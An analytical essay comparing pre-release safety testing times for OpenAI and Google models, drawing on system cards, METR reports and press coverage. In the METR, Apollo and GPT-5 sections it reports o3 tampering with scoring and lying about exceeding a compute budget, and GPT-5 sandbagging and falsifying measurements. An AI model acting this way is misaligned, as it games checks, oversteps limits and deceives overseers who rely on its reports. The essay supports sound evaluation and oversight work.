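OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, seems at first to contradict the Post. OpenAI writes that more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. If "early March" means the first ten days of the month, red-teamers had access for 64 to 73 days before the launch, or about ten weeks. Chen's estimate of about two and a half months is slightly too high.

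The red-teaming had four phases. Ten people worked on early checkpoints in the first, and 30 tried a version with early safeguards in the second. In the third, 65 people tested checkpoints and release candidates, and in the fourth, 65 tested final candidates through the iPhone app. These numbers add up to 170, so some people must have taken part in more than one phase. OpenAI gives no dates for the phases, so it isn't clear how many were over by 13 May. Its May update counted "more than 70" outside experts, which suggests that some joined after the launch.

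OpenAI asked the red-teamers mainly to look for risks from speech, such as the model imitating a user's voice or guessing personal traits from an accent. The May launch offered only text output, and OpenAI held the new voice feature back for further safety work. Much of the ten weeks therefore went to a feature that the public did not yet have. The preparedness team instead tested for catastrophic risks from hacking, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

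OpenAI says it ran these evaluations throughout training, with a final sweep before launch, which fits the representative's remark that his team had already tested an earlier version. The week reported by the Post was presumably the final sweep. So OpenAI spent about a week testing the model it meant to release, but its preparedness testing as a whole took longer.

Some of the work described in the system card could hardly have fitted into that week. To test whether the voice model could change political opinions, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again one week later, so the wait alone would have filled the week. The hacking tests fit a short period better, because a computer can run many attempts at once. Given ten attempts at each of 172 challenges, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional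 ones.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, because the model's written arguments had just crossed the lower limit of "medium" for persuasion. It rated the other three areas low. The employees who expected GPT-4o to pass were right, but passing doesn't prove that the testing was adequate, since a harmless model will usually pass whether the test is hurried or careful.

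METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after its text launch in May, so they had zero days with it before release and their results could not have affected the decision to launch. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in software, research and hacking and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

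As with o1-preview, a critic and the company could cite different testing times for the same release, one week and ten weeks, and both be correct. The week is more relevant to whether OpenAI checked for catastrophic risks before launch, because it covers the tests designed for that purpose on the version it released. The ten weeks are a better measure of how long outsiders had to look for everyday harms.

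### GPT-4 as a baseline

The "six months" for GPT-4 cover everything OpenAI did to prepare the model, including retraining it, while the "one week" for GPT-4o covers one set of tests on one version. Comparing the two suggests that testing time fell by about 96 percent in fourteen months, but a fairer comparison would use the same activity for both models.

| What is counted | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
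| Outside red-teaming before launch | At most 225 days | 64 to 73 days |
| Preparedness tests on the launch version | None, as the framework did not exist | About 7 days |
| Access for METR (then part of ARC) before launch | Early versions only, length undisclosed | None |

Only the first row lets us calculate the change. The red-teaming period before launch shrank by at most 72 percent, from 225 days to 64, and by less if GPT-4's experts got access some time after OpenAI began recruiting them. That is still a large drop, but OpenAI used about twice as many red-teamers for GPT-4o, and nobody has published the hours either group worked.

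GPT-4o does better than GPT-4 in the second row. OpenAI announced its preparedness team in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 launched, and the tests that took a week in May 2024 had no direct counterpart in 2023. It seems fair for critics to hold OpenAI to its own promises and object that it rushed its new protocol. But they can't also claim that GPT-4 went through the protocol at a more careful pace, because GPT-4 didn't go through it at all.

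GPT-4 was also an unusual release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) traces the company's external red-teaming to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. The practice was at most a few months old when OpenAI began looking for people to test GPT-4. The testers had to decide which dangers to look for in a language model this capable, and staff had to turn some of the testers' findings into automatic tests. OpenAI says it built these tests partly to compare later checkpoints faster.

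OpenAI didn't have to start that work from scratch for GPT-4o. It used a text-to-speech program to turn existing written test questions into audio and reused them on the voice model. For text and images, it reported no risks beyond those in its earlier system cards. GPT-4o also roughly matched the existing GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so its abilities in those areas were less new than GPT-4's had been. A developer could reasonably spend less time testing such a model, although it couldn't be sure how much was new until it had run the tests.

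Competition may also explain the shorter testing, but it wouldn't excuse it in the way that better tools would. In early 2023, OpenAI worried that it might set off a race. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that by 2025, according to sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. GPT-4 faced less competition, which makes it a generous standard. But if a developer tests for less time because its rivals are moving faster, the drop in testing time reflects the pressure that the measure is supposed to reveal.

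GPT-4's six months are a poor estimate of how long a careful test should take, because they included work that OpenAI only had to do once and some deliberate waiting. Even then, ARC never got the final model. The evidence from GPT-4o is narrower but more useful as a warning sign, and it is worrying however long GPT-4 took. OpenAI had recently written its own testing rules, and when it first applied them to a major launch, the date was already set and the person defending the tests said their timing was squeezed.

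## OpenAI o3: conflicting accounts of the same weeks

After it compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI promised to add time for safety testing before major launches. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The story covered OpenAI's recent models in general and o3 in particular, a then-unreleased reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, along with a smaller model called o4-mini. OpenAI and METR then both published longer testing times for o3 than the newspaper's sources had given.

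### What the Financial Times reported

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate models. They also said the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce risks. One person who had helped test o3 said OpenAI wanted to release it faster because there was more demand for it, and called this "a recipe for disaster" (quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). The sources contrasted the recent testing time with the six months spent on GPT-4.

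Some testers reportedly had less than a week to test o3. Windows Central links this figure to the expected launch date, saying OpenAI might release the model the following week. The figure was therefore partly a forecast, though o3 did launch that week. If testers had under seven days before the actual launch, their access began on 10 April at the earliest, one day before the story came out. If the sources expected a launch on Monday 14 April, it began on 8 April at the earliest. Either way, the sources were probably talking about people who had just received a version of o3 or were still waiting for one.

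Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says testers get days, "sometimes even less than a week", as if this were routine. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) turns the eight people familiar with the matter into eight staff members or outside testers who themselves have only days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reduces the story to testing time falling from months to days. All three rely on the same newspaper report, so they add no evidence. The safest reading is that some people had only days to test OpenAI's recent models.

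The story also included two complaints about how OpenAI tested, one of them about fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to training its models further on dangerous tasks and testing these customised versions, for example to see whether a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible. This takes special datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, an earlier small model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o could do a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for any newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the commitment but said that if the company was not "following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know".

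The other complaint, from a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, was that it is "bad practice" to evaluate one checkpoint of a model and release a different one.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient by automating part of it, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models. It acknowledged that there was no agreed standard for work such as fine-tuning, but said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In this reply, OpenAI gave a reason testing might take less time but did not deny that some testers had only days.

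Readers could check part of it five days later, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI writes that it ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then "a final automated eval sweep" on the launch candidates. Many of the tests it describes suit automation. In the hacking tests, each model made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 challenges, or over 1,600 attempts. In a new test, the model attacked two simulated computer networks. It had 30 trials on one and 16 on the other at each of three levels of help, or 138 runs for every version tested. OpenAI used an older model, o1-preview, to grade long answers about biological weapons, after comparing its grades with an expert's.

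Computers can do all of this in parallel, so a final round of tests could plausibly fit into a few days. The slow work came earlier, when somebody had to design the simulated networks and 19 scientists with doctorates had to answer questions about laboratory protocols so that OpenAI could compare their answers with the models'. OpenAI could reuse this work for later models.

But there was also more to test, because o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, o3 solved 89 percent of the high-school ones, 68 percent of the college ones and 59 percent of the professional ones. Given ten attempts a year earlier, GPT-4o had solved 19, 0 and 1 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of challenges may not be the same, but the difference is far too large for two extra attempts to explain. One of the newspaper's sources complained that OpenAI had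 tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Automation makes tests easier to run, but a person still has to work out what a much more capable model's results mean.

The system card only partly addresses the complaint about fine-tuning. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of o3 not to refuse dangerous requests, but it reports no biology results for a version trained on biological tasks. This may be what City AM meant when it wrote that, according to some researchers, the company no longer rigorously tested for biological weapons risks. OpenAI was still testing for them, since the card describes four sets of biology questions.

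The missing test matters because OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them at the framework's High level. On the questions about laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42 percent. The helpful-only o3 with web access beat that score, and every other version of o3 and o4-mini fell below it, so whether the model looked better than a typical expert depended on how OpenAI had set it up. Outsiders don't know how much higher the score would have been with further fine-tuning.

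### Fifteen days or three weeks

OpenAI writes that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days". METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, says the work took "only three weeks". Neither statement includes a start or end date.

The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, because three five-day weeks contain 15 of them. OpenAI may also have counted only the days of testing, while METR included the time it spent analysing the results and writing them up. Or METR may have rounded up, since 15 calendar days can fall across three calendar weeks. Without dates, the testing time is best recorded as 15 to 21 days.

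METR had finished its work by 16 April, since the system card of that date summarises its findings and links to its full report. Even by the shorter count, METR must have started working on the models by 1 April, at least ten days before the Financial Times reported that some testers would have less than a week.

| Period | Length | Start, if it ended at the launch on 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| From the announcement of o3 to its release | 117 days | 20 December 2024 |
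| METR's work, in METR's words | Three weeks | 26 March 2025 |
| METR's work, in OpenAI's words | 15 days | 1 April 2025 |
| Some testers, in the Financial Times | Less than a week | 10 April 2025 or later |

Other testers could still have had less than a week. OpenAI gave early access to the British and American government institutes, to Apollo Research, and to Pattern Labs, a company that tests hacking skills. It also hired outside red-teamers to attack the models with images. The card gives no dates or durations for any of this testing. The newspaper's sources may have belonged to one of these groups or to OpenAI's own staff, whose testing time the card doesn't give either.

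How long testers had also depends on which version of o3 is counted. OpenAI says outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". A tester could have had some version of o3 for weeks and the launch candidate for only a few days. If the tester told a reporter about the launch candidate and OpenAI counted from the first checkpoint, both accounts would be true. OpenAI doesn't say when it fixed the launch candidate or how much METR's checkpoints differed from it, so its claim that the checkpoints and launch candidate were nearly identical can't be checked for METR's tests.

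The 117 days in the table start on 20 December 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's next-generation o3 model will arrive early next year* reports that OpenAI presented o3 that day and invited safety researchers to test it before the public could use it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote "We are starting safety testing and red teaming now" in a post quoted in *o3 oh my*. OpenAI could reasonably describe this period as almost four months of testing.

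That figure is too high because the model changed. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its abstract reasoning test than the preview had. Any safety researcher who tested the preview in December was therefore testing a noticeably different model from the one released. The long wait also may not have been planned as testing time, because in December Sam Altman expected to launch o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards.

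### What the outside testers found

METR estimated that o3 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. For o4-mini, the task length was an hour and a quarter. Both models were more capable than the other public models METR had tested and exceeded its projections from earlier progress.

METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of its attempts. In one task, o3 had to make a program for a graphics chip run faster, and it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. It replaced the functions that measured time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. In another case, it found the correct answer in the test software's memory and submitted that, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR gave these attempts a score of zero.

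Haste could have made o3 look more capable than it is, although a hurried test usually makes a model look less capable. A team that had no time to look into suspiciously good scores would have counted the tampered attempts as successes, overrating o3's ability and missing its dishonesty. A team could also miss the cheating by running too few attempts. If o3 cheats on the graphics task 5 times in 24, a team that ran the task only four times would have about a 39 percent chance of seeing no cheating.

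METR did not think its results showed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it acknowledged that it had relatively little time and had tested the models only in simple agent set-ups. It expected more elicitation to improve performance, so its time-horizon estimates are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

Extra weeks would not have removed every limit on the testing. METR saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities, but sandbagging might not show in the model's outputs. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. An evaluator who had two months but saw only outputs still could not do that analysis. METR concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

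A long testing window doesn't guarantee much elicitation either. When METR later tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent roughly one workday eliciting the abilities of each. It worked without the companies' involvement, so it had no launch date to meet. An evaluator's own staffing and priorities can also keep elicitation short.

Apollo Research and Pattern Labs also produced substantial findings, but nobody has disclosed how long they had to test o3. In one scenario, Apollo gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original budget. Apollo still thought that catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It attributed the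 failures partly to o3 misjudging its progress, since the model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious one and abandoned its whole strategy. A better scaffold might help with this, so it would be useful to know whether Pattern Labs had time to build one.

### METR had longer than with GPT-4.5

OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025, seven weeks before o3. It called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet and said it had found no significant increase in safety risk in its tests. OpenAI gave METR seven days with an earlier checkpoint, and METR says this access began a week before the release. METR therefore had access from about 20 to 27 February, and it can't have spent longer than that on active testing.

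METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 to 21 days, at least twice as long as on the earlier release. METR's testing time therefore grew between the two releases, but the press then reported a cut.

The two facts are compatible because the Financial Times compared 2025 with 2023. Testing time could have shrunk much since GPT-4 and still have grown since February. The newspaper's "just days" also fairly describes the time METR got with GPT-4.5, weeks before the story.

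METR's own testing times don't show a fall from months to days, though, or any other clear trend. Nobody has disclosed how long METR's predecessor had GPT-4. METR had no time with GPT-4o before the launch, at most 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview, at most seven with GPT-4.5, and 15 to 21 with o3. The people who described a steep decline may have been thinking of OpenAI's internal testing, or of red-teamers and specialists who had worked on GPT-4 for months.

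The increase in testing time from GPT-4.5 to o3 is also smaller than it looks, because METR had two models to test in April and only one in February. If it divided its time equally, each April model got between 7.5 and 10.5 days, not much more than GPT-4.5 got. Dividing the time this way is a little unfair to OpenAI, since METR could use much of the same software for both models. But o3 was the more capable agent and cheated in ways that took effort to uncover, so it probably needed more of METR's time.

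OpenAI hasn't explained why METR got more time. It may have decided to give outside testers longer, or the launch may have slipped after METR had already received the models. The extra time would be evidence that OpenAI had become more careful only if the company gave it deliberately.

### New testing rules in the same week

The o3 launch was also the first under OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. The framework now covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

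This change makes testing times harder to compare. Persuasion tests can be slow, and one of GPT-4o's included a week's wait. A developer that skips them can finish sooner without rushing or automating anything. A fall in testing days after April 2025 could therefore partly reflect a decision to test for fewer dangers.

Experts disagree about whether that decision was careless. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with the problem through the company's terms of service. He added that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. If he is right, the dropped tests may have taken up time without giving much warning.

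Along with OpenAI's growing set of automated tests, the revision brought a provision that allows the company, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The provision doesn't specify how long testing must last, but it makes a competitor's behaviour a formal reason for OpenAI to change its rules. The newspaper's sources had described the same pressure when they blamed competition for the shorter tests.

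Adler's point about fine-tuning was that a framework also has to be followed. A similar complaint came up in 2026. A model rated High is supposed to trigger several protections, including some against deceptive behavior by a model that staff use heavily for internal research. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put those protections in place.

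OpenAI rated o3 below High, so it didn't have to produce the report on safeguards that a High rating requires. The company's rating of o3 relied on scores that it described as lower bounds, and it considered the model close to the High threshold in biology.

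## o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: when the tested version is not the released one

The former OpenAI employee who called it bad practice to evaluate one checkpoint and release another could point to o1, which OpenAI launched four months before o3. It was the full version of the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024, but the dangerous-capability results in its system card came from an earlier checkpoint. In 2025, Google gave outside groups weeks with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made a different version generally available. In both cases, the number of testing days is of little use without knowing which version the testers had.

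### Who tested which o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. Before the release, the US AI Safety Institute (which later became CAISI) and its UK counterpart tested the model together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the version they tested as an early one that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. An agent that writes a command in the wrong format can't run it, so it may fail a hacking task even when it has chosen the right attack.

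The institutes' staff spent part of their access working around these faults. They ran the model on practice tasks, read its attempts, adjusted the prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. With these fixes, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 succeeded 50 percent of the time on the British institute's software engineering tasks, while the best comparison model succeeded 67 percent of the time. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might have done better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

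They disclosed only that they had a "limited period" of access, so their number of days is left blank. Their report is also inconsistent about which version they tested. They call it early in one place and "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" in another. The first description is probably right, since it comes with an account of the faults. But someone who read only the second would record that two governments had tested the released model.

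METR also tested an earlier checkpoint, and has confirmed that it was neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, a more powerful version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes the summary of METR's findings in OpenAI's system card. With adapted software, the model did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR thought around 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. It didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. With earlier models, a little work had fixed perhaps half of such failures. If the same was true of this checkpoint, a few more days of work on the software might have removed about a third of all its failures.

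### The argument over the system card

Readers of the card noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's benchmarks, although people who used the new model mostly found it better. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version. It had tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way".

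Thezvi thought this made things worse. OpenAI had published the card with o1, under its name, to show that it had checked the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results came from a weaker model. OpenAI rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and autonomy. Thezvi suspected that the low ratings partly reflected the older checkpoint and poor elicitation. The checkpoint was also worse than o1-preview at resisting one set of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed this before the launch.

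When OpenAI later defended its testing of o3, it said the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the released model. Roon didn't claim that for o1, and instead argued that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more system cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. But testing a weaker checkpoint is a poor way to certify safety. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers need a version at least as capable as the released one, or a result so far below the danger level that the difference between versions can't matter.

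OpenAI may have repeated the tests on the final o1 without publishing the results. On 11 December, thezvi asked the company which parts of the card described the released model, but had received no substantive answer two days later. In the post, thezvi also asks how long before release OpenAI had "locked" the build. Nobody has disclosed this period, which is o1's final-version time.

The confusion also affected thezvi, whose post assumes that METR had tested the final o1, although METR says the card mentions an earlier checkpoint. If someone who spent hours on the card could get this wrong, a journalist compiling testing times from several cards probably would too.

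### Gemini 2.5 Pro's releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages, and the labels in its version names are dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first public release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases an "experimental" version, 03-25 | 0 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds details of its dangerous-capability tests | 34 |
| 6 May | Google releases Preview 05-06 | 42 |
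| 5 June | Google releases another preview, 06-05 | 72 |
| 17 June | General availability, version 06-17 | 84 |

The 6 May and 17 June dates are inferred from the version names. They fit the other evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Google revamps Gemini 2.5 Pro again, claiming superiority in coding and math* (2025) reported on 5 June that general availability was a couple of weeks away, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed the model as generally available by 27 June.

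PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* points out that anyone could use the "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. TIME reports that Google had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users by 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, explained why it had no safety report. She said the release was experimental and that Google had already run safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google also said it had completed internal evaluations before the launch, but did not answer questions about whether the British or American institutes had tested the model.

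According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, several outside groups tested Preview 05-06 with black-box access "for a number of weeks", the same phrase Google had used about Gemini 1.5 Pro a year earlier. They worked through AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, and could turn down or switch off the safety filters as far as AI Studio allows. Any other developer could apparently have done the same. Some groups worked full-time and others part-time, so even an exact number of weeks would not show how much work they did.

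Some of this testing was slow by design. In one exercise, specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a budget and a deadline, and used the model to plan their mission. Graders then judged whether the plan was scientifically and practically feasible. The specialists found the model's advice too general to enable a malicious actor. Another group found that Preview 05-06 was about as capable of scheming as other models. Google writes that it chose this version to get early findings, and that the groups did not test the final candidate for general availability.

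### Whether outsiders tested it before the public had it

Preview 05-06 was publicly available throughout the groups' testing. If the groups got it on 6 May and finished by 17 June, they had it for at most 42 days, and "a number of weeks" implies at least 14 days.

Some outside testing may have started earlier. According to TIME, Google's 28 April update already mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. They could have tested 03-25 or an unreleased copy of 05-06. Either way, there is no evidence that any outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, and Google has confirmed that UK AISI received it only after that date.

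Google can therefore say that outsiders had weeks with the model before general availability, while a critic can say that they are not known to have had it before the public did. The two counts end 84 days apart because Google dates the release to general availability and its critics date it to first public access. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public gets access to a model, name its outside testers, and publish exact testing timelines.

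Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The statement was accurate, but most readers would assume that the checks came before the launch. Google also named three of the other testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) but still published no testing dates.

Google reserves outside testing for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and by June 2025 it had arranged none for its smaller Flash models. A British minister was able to confirm UK AISI's testing of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. This is an improvement on spring 2025, when Google would not tell reporters whether the institute had its latest model. But calculating a testing time would also require knowing which version was tested and the dates.

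### Two clocks

An evaluator's time with a model needs to be measured both from when the evaluator first gets any version and from when it gets the version that the developer will release.

| Tester and model | Time with any version before launch | Time with the released version before launch |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | A "limited period" | Probably none |
| METR, o1 | Length undisclosed | None |
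| Outside groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting to 25 March | None known | None known |
| Outside groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting to 17 June | About 14 to 42 days | None |

Google could probably have given outsiders some time with the final Gemini. According to VentureBeat's *Google claims Gemini 2.5 Pro preview beats DeepSeek R1*, the company intended to make the 5 June preview generally available without changing the model. If it did, the final version existed for at least 12 days before general availability, and 12 days is how long METR was given to test o1-mini.

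The time testers spend with an early version is still worth recording. After weeks with it, they have working software and know where the model is weak, so they need less time with the final version. But unless the two versions are similar enough, early testing can't make up for having no time with the final one.

### When an earlier version is a sound substitute

Google's published safety framework has a rule for this. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google expects models developed before the next regular round of tests to stay under the critical level.

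Let C be the critical level, A the alert threshold, and g the most that a later version could gain before the next tests. A score below A rules out a later score of C only if g is no larger than C − A. Google chooses A but has to forecast g, and it became a little less confident in its forecast between May and June 2025. In the May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote "we can assume" that later models would not reach the critical level. In the June technical report, it called reaching that level "unlikely".

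Google relied on the rule even between model generations. It writes that its tests of Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. In testing, 03-25 crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but stayed below the critical level. The forecast was right, but Google could no longer use the rule to clear the next version for cyberattack risk. So it repeated some of its hacking tests on Preview 05-06 and relied on the March results for weapons, AI research and deception.

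One set of 48 hacking challenges shows how much the versions differed.

| Version | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03-25 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| 05-06 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| "Up to version 06-05" | 7 | 14 | 6 | 27 |

The total hardly changed from March to May, so on this test 03-25 was a good substitute for 05-06. It would have been a worse substitute for the June version, if that is what the last row measures. By then the model could solve half of the hard challenges, which Google rates at the level of an experienced security professional. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the comparison also depends on whether each version had a similar number of attempts.

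In *Gemini 2.5*, Google also uses the last row's label for the deception results. Google ran those tests on 03-25, but the label could easily lead a reader to think they were run on a June model.

A confirming re-test has to cover the dangerous skill itself, because two versions can be similar overall and still differ in that skill. Between March and May, Gemini's score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7 to 83.0 percent, while its score on a coding benchmark rose from 70.4 to 75.6. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* quotes a post by Google's chief executive saying that the June preview gained 24 points on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, that means winning about 53 percent of comparisons with its predecessor. This is a small overall gain, but the model could have improved much more at hacking.

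An early checkpoint is a poor substitute for the released model if the developer then does a lot more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Google credits this training with part of Gemini 2.5's improvement, and some of it involved using tools and completing multi-step tasks, the same skills that agent tests measure. New tools and settings can also change a model's scores without further training. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher in mathematics and coding when users let it reason for longer.

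o1's formatting faults are a harder case for Google's rule, which assumes fairly gradual progress. A modest amount of training could teach a model to write commands correctly, and many tasks it had failed might then succeed at once. Testers who see many such failures should expect a large g.

If an early checkpoint completes a dangerous task, the released model can probably do it too, at least for someone who gets past the safeguards. A failure is weaker evidence that the released model will also fail, because later training may add the missing skill. Safeguard test results may not apply to the released model at all, since training can make a model more or less willing to refuse.

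A re-test to confirm earlier results need not take long. The developer can run automated tests of the relevant skills on the final version, with the same software and number of attempts as before. If the scores match, the findings of slower tests, such as the exercise with mock attackers, probably still apply. But a small re-test can miss a real change. For o1's score of 45 percent on 40 challenges, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, so a re-test of that size could easily miss a 10-point improvement.

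## GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's testing after the 2025 criticism

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost four months after the Financial Times story about rushed testing. METR had more time with it before launch than with any earlier OpenAI model for which dates are available. Over the following year, the outside tests with known lengths got shorter again, but OpenAI also delayed one model because of its own test results and reportedly shelved another.

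### GPT-5: four weeks and a look at the model's reasoning

METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen. That gave METR at most 22 days (16 weekdays) to produce them, consistent with its own figure of three weeks. The access window was 28 calendar days (20 weekdays), which just reaches the twenty business days in the European code of practice, but the documented testing was shorter.

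Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks attacking GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is hardly an outsider because it is OpenAI's largest investor. UK AISI started even earlier, in May 2025, by attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025). The two met roughly once a week, and OpenAI set up special configurations for the institute to attack. This work began 68 to 98 days before the GPT-5 launch, but it covered safeguards in both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, so it can't be counted as time with GPT-5 itself.

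METR also got better access than it had for o3, when it couldn't rule out sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) from outputs alone. For GPT-5, METR could read the model's reasoning traces, or chain of thought, and used an AI model to review them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of written questions about the model and the company, and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

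From this evidence, METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to produce future models that could greatly speed up AI research or survive and spread without human help. By "incremental" it meant a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Extra weeks of reading outputs would not have supported this conclusion, because METR needed to know whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that might hide its abilities.

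METR's finding on sandbagging applied to its own tests. Apollo Research built scenarios in which GPT-5 would lose abilities if it did well, and in those the model sometimes sandbagged. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also describes the model submitting falsified measurements to auditors, though it deceived less often than o3. Chen's list doesn't include a testing time for Apollo's work on GPT-5.

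### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: most of the window came before the results

METR had 10 to 15 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. METR published a log of its access, which is rare.

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets that checkpoint's reasoning traces and sends OpenAI its written questions |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint |
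| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns METR that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally re-run its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

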